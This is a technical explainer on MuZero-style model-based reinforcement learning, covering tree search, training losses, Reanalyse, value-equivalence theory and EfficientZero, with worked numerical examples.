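The *representation function*, h, turns the real observations so far into a latent state, s⁰. The *dynamics function*, g, takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function*, f, takes a latent state and outputs a policy p and a value v. The superscript k is the number of steps taken inside the model, so s³ is the latent state after three imagined actions.

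On Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The frames alone contain 884,736 colour values, and h compresses the whole input into a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers per cell, or 9,216 in total. From then on, g works on that grid rather than on images, so an imagined step takes much less computation than encoding a real observation. For Go, h receives the last eight board positions. For chess it receives the last 100, because the network could not predict draws correctly with fewer.

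MuZero has no decoder, so its latent state only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, a term the next section defines formally. Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* still uses MuZero as its example of a value-equivalent model.

The dynamics function is also deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result. DreamerV3 instead samples one of several possible outcomes. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the modeling of chance events to later work.

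### One simulation of the search

The search builds a tree in which the root is s⁰, each node is a latent state, and each branch is an action. For every action a from a state s, the tree stores the number of visits N, the average return Q, the probability P that the policy network gave the action (its *prior*), and the predicted reward and next state.

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The name comes from older Go programs, which judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. MuZero uses its value network's estimate instead. Each simulation has three stages.

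1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search takes the action with the highest score, moves to the stored next state, and repeats this until it reaches an action it has not tried before. The score is

   Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × [√ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))] × [c₁ + ln((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

   where ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions from s, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652.

2. *Expansion.* The search calls g once to get the reward and latent state that follow from the new action. It then calls f once to get that state's policy and value, and adds the state to the tree.

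3. *Backup.* The search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new state. For a path of l actions, the return from the root is

   G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

For each action on the path, MuZero updates the average value Q with the return from that point on and adds one to the visit count. In two-player games, the sign of the return changes with the player.

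The score balances Q, which favours actions that have turned out well so far, against a term that favours actions to which the policy network assigns high probability. The second term shrinks as an action's visit count grows, so the search eventually tries the alternatives. The logarithm has little effect, raising the last factor only from 1.25 to about 1.29 even after 800 visits.

This balance only works if Q and P are of similar size. The prior P is a probability, while Q could be in the thousands in some Atari games, and P would then have little effect. MuZero therefore rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. DreamerV3 has the same problem with its entropy term and solves it by scaling returns across a batch.

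### A search worked by hand

In an invented game, the agent can go left or right. Going left picks up a coin worth 0.1 and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads into a corridor, where going right again picks up a coin worth 1 and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, the best return from the start is 0.9.

Suppose the dynamics function already predicts rewards correctly, but the prediction function is still poor. At the start, it gives left a prior of 0.6 and right a prior of 0.4, and estimates the value at 0.3. In the corridor, it gives right a prior of 0.7 and estimates the value at 0.5.

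The example follows two conventions in *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, posted by ipsec. An untried action has Q = 0, and each state counts as visited once when it joins the tree. The quantity under the square root is therefore 1 in the first simulation, 2 in the second, and so on. All values already lie between 0 and 1, so the example skips the rescaling.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Return | Left: N and Q | Right: N and Q |
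|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Left | 0.10 | 1, 0.10 | 0, none |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | Right | 0.45 | 1, 0.10 | 1, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Right, right | 0.90 | 1, 0.10 | 2, 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.01 | Right, right, any | 0.90 | 1, 0.10 | 3, 0.75 |

In simulation 1, left scores 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 and right scores 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.50, so the search goes left and finds the small coin.

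In simulation 2, left scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 1.25 × √2 / 2, or 0.63. Right is still untried and scores 0.4 × 1.25 × √2, or 0.71. The search goes right, where the reward is 0 and the corridor's estimated value is 0.5, so the return is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Simulation 3 continues through the corridor and reaches the large coin, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. The average for right rises to 0.675. Simulation 4 takes the same route and tries one more action after the game has ended. The model predicts zero reward and zero value there, so the return is again 0.90.

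Left now has one visit and right has three, so the search policy is 25% left and 75% right, compared with 60% and 40% from the policy network. The search value is the average of the network's estimate for the start and the four returns, which is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.53. Without making a real move, the agent has improved its policy and raised its value estimate from the network's 0.3 to 0.53, closer to the correct 0.9.

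The quality of the search policy depends on the number of simulations. After a single simulation, the policy would have assigned 100% probability to left, which is worse than the policy the network proposed.

To choose a real move in Atari, MuZero samples from the visit counts after raising each to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. The agent in the example goes right 75% of the time at T = 1, 90% at T = 0.5 and almost 99% at T = 0.25. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T through these three settings as training progressed, so the agent gradually explored less. During training, MuZero also mixes 25% random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes examines moves to which the policy network assigns low probability.

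### The training loss

After every move, the agent stores the observation, the action, the reward, the search policy and the search value. Training picks a position t from a stored game and encodes it with h. It then applies g five times, using the actions that the agent actually took, and compares the predictions at each step with what the record contains for that moment. The loss is

lₜ = Σ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

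The sum runs from k = 0 to K = 5, with no reward term at k = 0. The last term discourages large weights.

| Prediction | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rᵏ | u | The reward that the environment gave at that step |
| Value vᵏ | z | The real rewards over the next n steps, plus the discounted search value of the position reached |
| Policy pᵏ | π | The share of visits each action received in the search at that position |

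Suppose training starts from position 100 of a stored game. At k = 3, training compares the model's value and policy with the targets for position 103. The model doesn't receive the observation at position 103 in training, but the agent received it during the game and based its search on it. If an enemy was about to hit the player at that point, the search gave the position a low value and gave most of its visits to dodging. The model can predict this from position 100 only if its latent state tracks the enemy. No target depends on the colour of the background, so the model can ignore it.

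The formula for the value target is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

where ν is the search value. On Atari, n is 10 and γ is 0.997. Suppose that the agent earned a single reward of 1 on the third of these ten steps, and that the search value at the end was 5. The target is then 0.994 × 1 + 0.970 × 5, or about 5.85. In board games, the target is simply the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

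MuZero's value target, like DreamerV3's lambda-return, combines rewards with a later value estimate. Its rewards come from recorded play, whereas those in the lambda-return come mostly from the model.

MuZero faces the same wide variation in Atari scores as DreamerV3 and handles it similarly. It compresses rewards and values with a function that grows roughly like a square root, so 1,000 becomes about 32. It then encodes the results as two-hot targets over 601 bins from −300 to 300. These bins cover values up to about 59,000 before compression, a far smaller range than DreamerV3's. Hafner and colleagues tested an earlier transformation of this kind and found it less effective than symlog on average.

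Each of the five steps feeds the next, so gradients from errors at the fifth step also pass through all the earlier ones. MuZero divides the losses by K and halves the gradient where it enters g, which keeps the size of an update about the same however many steps the model unrolls.

### How search and networks improve each other

Training and play run in parallel. Some machines play games with the latest copy of the networks and send the results to a shared buffer. Others train the networks on that buffer and publish a new copy every 1,000 training steps.

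In the coin game, training moves the policy network from 60% left towards the search policy of 25% left. If the network learned that target exactly and nothing else changed, all four simulations of the next search would go right, ignoring noise. The search would then reach the large coin on its second simulation instead of its third. In a longer game, it could use the saved simulations to look further ahead. A better value network also helps, because it lets the search identify promising positions before reaching a reward.

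A reader of *MuZero Intuition* objected that the policy loss compares two network outputs, neither of which contains evidence from the environment. Schrittwieser replied that the search combines many value estimates, so its policy is better than the network's first guess and worth copying. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a more exact result, that the visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem that raises the expected value while keeping the policy close to the prior. One search therefore tends to change the policy moderately, and large improvements take many rounds.

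This only helps if the model and the values are roughly right. If the model wrongly predicted that the large coin was on the left, the search would favour going left, and the policy network would learn to do so. Real play corrects such a mistake, because the agent goes left, earns only 0.1, and that reward becomes a training target. An agent that never tests its model's predictions doesn't get this correction.

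MuZero uses most of its computation for generating games through self-play. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 16 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) for training and 1,000 for self-play on each board game, and 8 for training and 32 for self-play on each Atari game. Self-play takes a smaller share on Atari because each decision uses 50 simulations instead of 800, and because the dynamics function g is small compared with the representation function h.

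### Reanalyse: new targets for old games

The search policy stored with a game reflects the networks at the time the game was played. A position from early in training might have a target of 60% left, even though the current networks would clearly favour going right. Training on that target again would push the policy network towards an outdated policy.

*Reanalyse* reruns the search on stored observations, actions and rewards with the latest networks. The new visit counts replace the old policy target. The agent doesn't have to act in the environment again, so it can repeat this on the same game any number of times, and the targets improve as the networks do. Ordinary experience replay also reuses old data, but it trains on the same targets each time. The two methods can work together.

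Suppose the coin-game agent once went left and collected 0.1. It has since learned from other games that the corridor leads to a large coin. If it reanalyses the old game, the search at the first position now favours going right, so the policy network can learn a better move from a game in which the agent never made it.

In the 2019 version, 80% of policy targets came from a fresh search. The value target used five real rewards instead of ten, followed by an estimate from a recent copy of the value network instead of the stored search value. Schrittwieser and colleagues also drew 2.0 training samples per stored state, compared with 0.1 in ordinary MuZero.

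The value target still has a weakness, because its five rewards come from the old moves. In the coin game, it would include the 0.1 from going left, even if the current policy would go right. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing these rewards would help. They trained one agent on five-step returns and another on the search value alone, with 20 million frames per Atari game. The first had a median human-normalised score of 127%, and the second 115%. Keeping the rewards apparently helped even though they came from an outdated policy, perhaps because the search value contains larger errors of its own.

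They also varied the proportion of targets that come from old games. At 99.5%, the agent searches 199 old positions for every new one. They kept the number of searches and updates constant, so only the amount of new experience changed:

| Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |

The median score fell by only about a quarter with a tenth of the frames, and by about 90% with a hundredth, though it stayed above the human reference. Reanalyse can therefore replace a lot of new experience, but an agent still needs enough of it to encounter the situations that matter. Reanalyse also doesn't reduce computation, because every new target requires a full search, run on an old position instead of a new one.

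At 100%, the agent learns entirely from recorded data. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this version MuZero Unplugged. They tested it on recordings of DQN, an older model-free agent, playing 46 Atari games. In 44 games, it matched or beat the agent that had produced the data.

The policy network's median score was 54% of the older agent's level when it learned to imitate the recorded actions, and 203% when it learned from visit counts. It played without search in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training targets.

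An agent that learns only from recordings cannot correct its errors through real play. If an action never appears in the data, the model cannot learn what reward it earns. Small datasets also hurt performance. On a pole-balancing task with 40 recorded episodes, MuZero Unplugged scored 343 out of a possible 1,000 points, against 869 for the best of the older methods. Its performance peaked early in training and then declined as the networks memorised the data.

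*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaces the full search with a single imagined step when learning from recorded play. The agent uses this step to estimate how much better an action is than average. On the same hardware, this method took 1 hour to reach a score that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours, and it scored 43% higher overall on the Atari recordings. Search may still be worthwhile during live play, where the agent can test and correct its model.

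### MuZero and DreamerV3 compared

| | DreamerV3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | The next latent state, the reward, whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the observation | The next latent state, the reward, the value and the policy |
| Later observations in a training sequence | The model must predict their codes and reconstruct them | They affect the targets only through the searches based on them |
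| Dynamics | Random | Deterministic |
| Rollouts for training | 15 steps, with actions from the current policy | 5 steps, with the actions recorded in real play |
| The policy learns from | Whether an imagined return beats the critic's estimate | The visit counts of a search |
| The value learns from | Mostly imagined rewards | Real rewards and a later value estimate |
| Lookahead before each action | None | 50 simulations on Atari, 800 in board games |

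MuZero's model can ignore anything that doesn't affect reward, value or policy. But before the agent has earned any reward, MuZero's reward and value targets are all close to zero and its visit counts reflect little besides random noise, so its model has little to learn from. DreamerV3 can still learn at that stage by reconstructing observations. MuZero therefore depends more than DreamerV3 on finding its first rewards early.

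DreamerV3's policy learns from imagined returns, so an error in the predicted rewards can directly reinforce a bad action. In MuZero, such an error can distort the search and, through it, the policy. But MuZero's value targets include real rewards, which limit how far its values can drift from what the agent experiences.

DreamerV3 runs its networks once to choose an action, while MuZero also runs g and f for every simulation. In a basic search, the simulations must run one after another because each path is chosen using the results so far. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, a search of 800 simulations in Go takes about 0.1 seconds. This is fast enough for a board game, but it would limit a robot to ten decisions a second.

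Total training compute is harder to compare. DreamerV3 avoids search but generates 480 imagined steps per real decision on the full Atari benchmark, compared with MuZero's 50 simulations. It can run those steps in large batches, and training on 200 million frames takes 7.7 days on one GPU. The 2019 version of MuZero with Reanalyse took 12 hours for the same number of frames, but on 40 TPUs, or 20 chip-days. This comparison is rough because the chips differ. Hafner and colleagues also point out that MuZero is difficult to reproduce because it has several complex components and its developers did not release their code.

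## What does it mean for a model to be value-equivalent?

MuZero's loss compares rewards, values and policies, so its latent states can differ from the real situation in every other way. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) sets out what such a model still has to get right.

Their definition uses the *Bellman operator* of a policy π. It takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and returns an updated function:

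T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is an action drawn from the policy and S′ is the next state. This is the maze's Bellman update with the policy's own actions in place of the best one. Applying it repeatedly to any starting function leads to the value of π. A learned model has its own version of the operator, T̃_π, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next states. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

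T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

This equation depends on the next state only through the average of v, so a model can predict the wrong next state as long as that average is the same.

### An example with four states

In a toy example, a robot is either in a hall or at a charging dock, and a lamp is either on or off, which gives four states. At each step, the robot can stay or move to the other location. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins at the dock and 0 for each step that begins in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After every step, the lamp is on or off with equal probability. The best policy is to move to the dock and stay there, which has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 at the dock and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the hall.

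Suppose a model predicts movement and reward correctly but also predicts that the lamp never changes, which is wrong half the time. For any function that depends only on the robot's place, this model gives the same updates as the environment under every policy. A planner that starts with all values at 0 and repeatedly applies the update for the best action produces only functions of this kind, so it reaches the same values, 10 and 9, and the same best policy as it would with the environment.

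If we add a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the steady-lamp model is no longer value-equivalent. At the dock with the lamp on, the real update gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, while the model gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only remove models from the value-equivalent class. When all policies and all functions are included, only a perfect model qualifies, so no model qualifies if the agent's network cannot represent a perfect one.

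They also bound how fast the class shrinks. A model of the transitions between |S| states under |A| actions has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers, which is 24 for the robot. With m independent policies and k independent functions, at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) stay free. For the robot, "always stay" and "always cross" are enough to cover every policy, so m is 2. Functions of place alone have k = 2, so the bound is 4 × (8 − 4) = 16. The actual figure is 8 because movement in this example is certain, which leaves free only the probability that the lamp is on after each of the eight combinations of state and action.

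Adding more functions cannot make up for leaving out policies. Suppose the robot is untrained and follows a policy of choosing at random between staying and crossing, which has a value of 5.5 at the dock and 4.5 in the hall. Another model swaps the two actions, so it predicts that "stay" moves the robot and "cross" doesn't. Under the random policy, the robot still has an even chance of ending up in either place, so the swapped model gives exact updates for every function.

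A planner that uses this model to improve the policy will choose "stay" in the hall, because the model predicts that staying leads to the dock. The predicted value is 9, but the real robot stays in the hall forever and earns 0.

The swap would increase MuZero's loss, because MuZero trains the model on the recorded actions. But if the robot always stays, a model in which the door to the dock is locked makes exact predictions for everything the robot does, and a planner using that model would find no benefit in leaving the hall.

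### Proper value equivalence

Planning doesn't require every single update to match. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, defined an order-k version, in which the model has to match the environment only after k updates in a row:

T_π^k v = T̃_π^k v

This allows errors in one step that later steps cancel out. If the set of functions is closed under the real updates, replacing k with a multiple of k never shrinks the class of acceptable models and sometimes enlarges it.

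As k grows without limit, the choice of starting function stops mattering, because repeated updates turn any function into the value of the policy. The condition then becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the policy's value in the model. Grimm and colleagues call this *proper value equivalence*. Whoever designs the agent no longer has to choose a set of functions, only a set of policies.

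A model can satisfy this condition while predicting a different future. For example, a model could give the robot 0.9 for crossing from the hall but leave it in the hall. Under the robot's best policy, the robot in this model tries to cross forever, and its value is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, exactly as in reality. But starting from a function that is 0 everywhere, a single update in the hall gives 0 in reality and 0.9 in the model. Grimm and colleagues found something similar when they trained models of a grid world with four rooms. In one model that gave every policy its correct value, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow.

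A model is sufficient for optimal planning if it is properly equivalent for all *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. At least one deterministic policy is optimal in an environment of this kind, so a model that gives the correct value for each of them can be used to find an optimal policy. All of them must be included because any omitted policy might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it.

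Leaving out random policies can make the class of value-equivalent models larger. A random policy can go back and forth between two states before moving on, and its value then depends on details of the dynamics that don't affect the value of any deterministic policy. The extra freedom helped in practice when Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of their models. Those trained only on deterministic policies produced better plans than those trained on all policies.

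The condition is sufficient but not necessary for finding the best plan. For example, one policy has the robot stay when the lamp is on and cross when it is off. At the dock with the lamp on, this policy's true value is 5.95, but its value under the steady-lamp model is 10. The model therefore fails the test for the set of all deterministic policies, even though it leads to the best plan. It passes if the set contains only policies that ignore the lamp.

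Grimm and colleagues also connected their definition to MuZero's training. For some constant C,

C × E[MuZero's loss] ≥ (error in proper value equivalence for π)²

where π is the policy that generated the data. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore also limits how wrong the model can be about the value of that policy. The proof simplifies MuZero by using squared errors and treating the search value as equal to the network's value, and it assumes that errors in value are not concentrated in rarely visited states.

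The bound covers a single policy, so it doesn't extend to the better policies that MuZero searches for. The guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to be value-equivalent for all deterministic policies. He et al. later found that trained MuZero models generalise poorly to unfamiliar policies.

Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and training the model to predict those values too. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game, this slightly improved the median score compared with a version of MuZero without a replay buffer. They point out that a replay buffer may provide some of the same benefit, since it also contains the actions of older policies. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that standard MuZero needs the change.

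### Earlier versions of the idea

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed *value-aware model learning*, or VAML, in 2013 and developed it further in 2017. VAML trains a model so that value updates computed with it are close to those computed with the real environment. Because the optimal value function is not yet known, VAML minimises the worst error over a family of possible value functions. Farahmand's 2018 version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current value estimate instead and retrains the model as the estimate changes.

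The predictron and value prediction networks, both from 2017, added a latent state learned together with the values. Grimm and colleagues interpret both as forms of value equivalence. The predictron chooses no actions, so in effect it covers a single policy, but its model must predict values for several artificial rewards. A value prediction network covers many action sequences but only one value function. MuZero also covers many action sequences, and its model must predict the policy as well as the value. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that this wider coverage may explain MuZero's stronger results, but MuZero also differed from the earlier methods in its search and in how much computation it used.

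### Why a perfect stochastic model can have a higher loss

The definition of value equivalence compares averages, but training uses samples. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this causes problems when the model is stochastic (it samples its predictions), as DreamerV3's is.

The MuZero and IterVAML losses can be described as members of one family with two settings, m and b. The model predicts m steps ahead, and the training target includes b real rewards followed by a value estimate. IterVAML uses b = 0, and MuZero uses b of at least 1. When m = 0, the model isn't used, and the loss becomes ordinary model-free value learning.

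A loss is *uncalibrated* if an incorrect model can minimise it even when the agent could have learned a correct one. Suppose a coin flip leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A perfect stochastic model samples its own outcome, which differs from the real one half the time. The squared error is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so the expected loss is 0.5. A deterministic model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way. Training therefore favours the deterministic model, even though the state it predicts never occurs.

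The expected loss has three parts:

expected loss = (model's mean − true mean)² + model's variance + environment's variance

Both models have the correct mean, and the environment contributes 0.25 to the loss in either case. The stochastic model's loss is higher only because its own predictions vary, which adds another 0.25.

The deterministic model in this example gets the average value right, but it may not if the coin is biased. Suppose the coin leads to the state worth 1 with 60% probability and to the state worth 0 otherwise, and the deterministic model can only predict one of these two states. The expected loss is the sum of the squared bias, the model's variance and the environment's variance. The correct model has a loss of 0 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, while a model that always predicts the better state has a loss of 0.16 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.40. Training therefore selects the second model,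 which estimates the value at 1 instead of 0.6.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by sampling several next states from the model, averaging their values, and subtracting an estimate of the variance of that average. With two samples worth v₁ and v₂, the corrected loss is

[(v₁ + v₂)/2 − v]² − (v₁ − v₂)²/4

where v is the value of the real next state. For the biased coin, the expected loss of the correct model falls to 0.24, while the model that always predicts the better state remains at 0.40. The correction is cheap because the extra samples come from the model, not from the real environment.

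MuZero has a further problem because it trains its value function through the same loss. Even a perfect stochastic model will sometimes sample the state worth 1 when the real coin led to the state worth 0. Training then lowers the value of the better state, and the opposite mismatch raises the value of the worse one. With a fair coin and no other training signal, both values would settle at 0.5. MuZero's loss also includes value predictions for real states, made without a model step. If those had equal weight, the two values would settle at 0.75 and 0.25 instead of the correct 1 and 0.

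The variance correction doesn't solve this, because it only makes the average value correct, not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary Bellman update.

None of this affects the original MuZero, whose model is deterministic. A deterministic model can be enough even in a random environment. Voelcker and colleagues prove that if the state space is connected and bounded in a suitable sense, and values change continuously across it, some state always has exactly the average value of the possible next states. The model can then predict that state. The proof covers only one step and one value function, and it doesn't show that training will find the right model.

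### Does the correction help in practice?

Voelcker and colleagues first tested their correction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, using a fixed policy and known rewards. The corrected loss with b = 0 gave the most accurate values except in nearly deterministic environments, where it had no advantage. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss performed badly even in those, because the size of its error depends on the randomness of the model, not of the environment, and the models started out highly random.

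They then trained agents on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks, the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style agent on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. With b = 0, it made little difference on either. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, perhaps because random predictions make it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with b = 0 did best. The correction therefore matters most for agents that combine a stochastic model with MuZero's way of learning values, and stochastic models are not always better.

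In *λ-models*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) added random noise to a humanoid's actions. At the highest noise level, the agent with the MuZero loss did no better than a baseline without any value-based model loss, while the IterVAML agent kept some of its advantage. The researchers attributed the MuZero agent's drop in performance to bias in MuZero's value learning. But their models were deterministic, and according to the 2025 analysis the MuZero loss is calibrated for such models, so the drop may have had another cause.

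### Should a model learn from value alone?

The main argument for value-only training is that no agent can model everything, so it shouldn't use capacity on details that don't affect its decisions. Training a model to make the observed transitions as likely as possible doesn't distinguish those details from the ones that do.

A small example, based on a proof by Grimm and colleagues, shows how a model fitted to predict the next state can get values wrong. From state A, the next state is A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3, C with 0.3 and D with 0. The model has one adjustable number, the probability of remaining in A, and divides the rest equally among B, C and D. Maximum likelihood training sets that number to 0.4, which gives B a probability of 0.2. If B is worth 1 and the other states are worth 0, the model's estimate of the next state's expected value is 0.2, but the true figure is 0.3.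 Training the model to match values would instead set the probability of remaining in A to 0.1, which is far from the true 0.4 but gives B a probability of 0.3 and therefore the correct value.

Grimm and colleagues found the same advantage in experiments on two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. They trained models of limited capacity on data from random actions, then used the models to plan. The value-trained models led to better policies than the likelihood-trained ones, especially when capacity was very limited. In *λ-models*, Voelcker and colleagues also found that the MuZero loss gave a steady benefit with smaller networks.

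The argument against value equivalence is that value is a weak training signal, especially early on, when the agent's estimates are mostly wrong. A value-equivalent model is also tied to one task. If the robot's owner starts rewarding it for being at the dock with the lamp on, a model that treats the lamp as steady becomes useless, while a model that had learned the lamp's behaviour would need only a new reward function.

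Many agents therefore add an auxiliary loss. A common one is *self-prediction*, where the model learns to predict the encoder's latent state for the next observation, much as MR.Q does.

In *λ-models*, Voelcker and colleagues compared three versions of an agent, all trained with a self-prediction loss. One added the MuZero loss, another added the IterVAML loss, and the third added neither. With networks of the usual size, the value-based losses gave a clear gain only on the hardest of the three tasks, which was to make a humanoid run. On the other two, with a simulated walker and a four-legged robot, they neither helped much nor did harm. Self-prediction seems to have given the model most of what it needed on these easier tasks.

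They also removed both the latent space and self-prediction, so that the model predicted observations directly. The IterVAML agent then failed completely, and none of its eight runs got past 100,000 steps. With a latent space and self-prediction, IterVAML did about as well as MuZero's loss, although previous researchers had concluded from similar failures that it was impractical. When the MuZero agent predicted observations directly, it did better without the auxiliary loss. Whether an auxiliary loss helps therefore depends on what the model has to predict.

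The 2025 experiments give stronger evidence that the two kinds of loss complement each other. When Voelcker and colleagues removed self-prediction, their agents failed completely on the humanoid tasks and struggled on the dog tasks. Agents trained with self-prediction but without the value-based loss also learned nothing useful on the humanoid tasks.

An Atari result supports the same conclusion. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) started with an agent that already used self-prediction and trained its predicted states to give the same action values as the real ones. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose from 33.7% to 39.7% of the human reference. Adding reward prediction instead raised it only to 35.4%.

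A simpler version of the value loss, which copied the network's current value for the action taken, lowered the score to 30.9%. Yue and colleagues think it conflicted with ordinary value learning, which was moving the same estimate towards a newer target.

Self-prediction can lead to wrong value estimates in random environments. A deterministic model trained by self-prediction learns to predict the average of the possible next latent states, and the value of that average state can differ from the average of their values. Suppose a coin flip leads to latent state −1 or 1, both worth 1. The model predicts their average, 0, a state that may never occur and to which the value network could assign any number. The two losses agree only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

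The experiments support combining a value-based loss with some prediction of observations or latent states, at least when data are limited. This fits DreamerV3's reliance on reconstruction. The original MuZero, which trained on 20 billion Atari frames without an auxiliary loss, shows that an agent can do without one if it has enough experience.

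## How was search extended to little data, continuous actions and chance?

With only 100,000 steps per Atari game, MuZero's median score was 23% of the human reference. The original version also has to list every possible action, so it can't control a robot joint that can turn by any amount. And it assumes each action has a single outcome, which isn't true in a game with dice. Researchers have since worked around each of these limits, usually by replacing one part of MuZero.

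### Little data: EfficientZero

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, started from MuZero with Reanalyse and made three main changes. The most important is a *consistency loss*, a form of self-prediction. It pulls the dynamics function's predicted state, ŝ, towards the state s that the representation function computes from the new observation:

L = −cos( sg[P₁(s)], P₂(P₁(ŝ)) )

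Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, and sg is a stop-gradient, which keeps the encoding fixed. EfficientZero applies this loss at each of the five imagined steps. The loss gives the model far more to learn from than the reward does, because the latent state has 2,304 numbers at each step and the reward is a single number.

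To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues froze two trained models, one with the loss and one without, and trained a decoder to turn their latent states back into images. Both models' encodings of the current frame gave good images, but only the model with the loss gave recognisable images from predicted states. Without the loss, the dynamics function produced latent states unlike the encoder's. Removing the loss cut the mean score on 26 Atari games from 194% to 88% of the human reference, while removing either of the other two changes left it at almost 150%.

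Another change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, if the paddle stays still, anyone can see that it will miss the ball, but it is hard to say at exactly which step the point will be lost. Suppose the model predicts the loss at step 3 and it happens at step 4. MuZero's reward predictions are then wrong at both steps. The search doesn't need this precision, because it only uses the discounted sum of rewards along a path. EfficientZero therefore predicts that sum directly and calls it the *value prefix*:

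r¹ + γr² + … + γᵏ⁻¹rᵏ

A small recurrent network reads the predicted latent states in order and outputs the sum so far after each one. In the Pong example, only the sum at step 3 is wrong.

Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps. Predicting each reward fitted the training data better, but predicting the value prefix gave a much smaller error on held-out data five steps ahead. They say the value prefix helps most where rewards are rare, as in Pong, and less where they are frequent, as in Q*bert. Their scores don't support this very well, because without the value prefix the Pong score fell only from 20.1 to 16.8, while the Q*bert score fell by more than half.

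The remaining change deals with stale value targets, which include rewards that an older policy earned. EfficientZero uses fewer of these rewards as the data get older:

number of real rewards = max(1, 5 − ⌊age / 30,000⌋)

The age is the number of training steps since the agent collected the data. A position recorded at training step 10,000 and replayed at step 80,000 is 70,000 steps old, so its target uses three real rewards instead of five. A fresh search from the position reached after those rewards supplies the rest of the value, which doubles the computation for reanalysis. In a test on eight games, the shorter horizon seemed to matter more than the fresh search. On Q*bert, for example, the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 with a fixed horizon, but only to 14,738 without the value from the fresh search.

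EfficientZero also fixes a weakness in how MuZero rescales its action values to between 0 and 1. If every value in the tree lies between 0 and 0.0001, rescaling turns tiny differences, which may be only network error, into large ones. To prevent this, EfficientZero divides by the range of values in the tree or by 0.01, whichever is larger. DreamerV3 similarly shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones.

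Besides the 26 Atari games, Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on only three simple control tasks.

### What EfficientZero V2 changed

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further by using no recorded rewards in the value targets for old positions. The target is instead the average value that a fresh search finds for the position. Reanalyse already runs that search to get a policy target, so the value target takes no extra computation.

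The accuracy of a search value depends on the model, so EfficientZero V2 still uses five real rewards during the first 40,000 training steps, when the model is poor. It also uses them for the newest 20,000 transitions in the buffer, which are not yet stale. This is consistent with the earlier MuZero result in which five real rewards worked slightly better than the search value alone.

Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error of the search value, and the bound shrinks as the number of simulations grows. This bound can't hold in general, because more simulations only reduce errors that differ from one simulation to the next. If the value network overestimates every state by the same amount, averaging 32 simulations leaves nearly all of that error in place.

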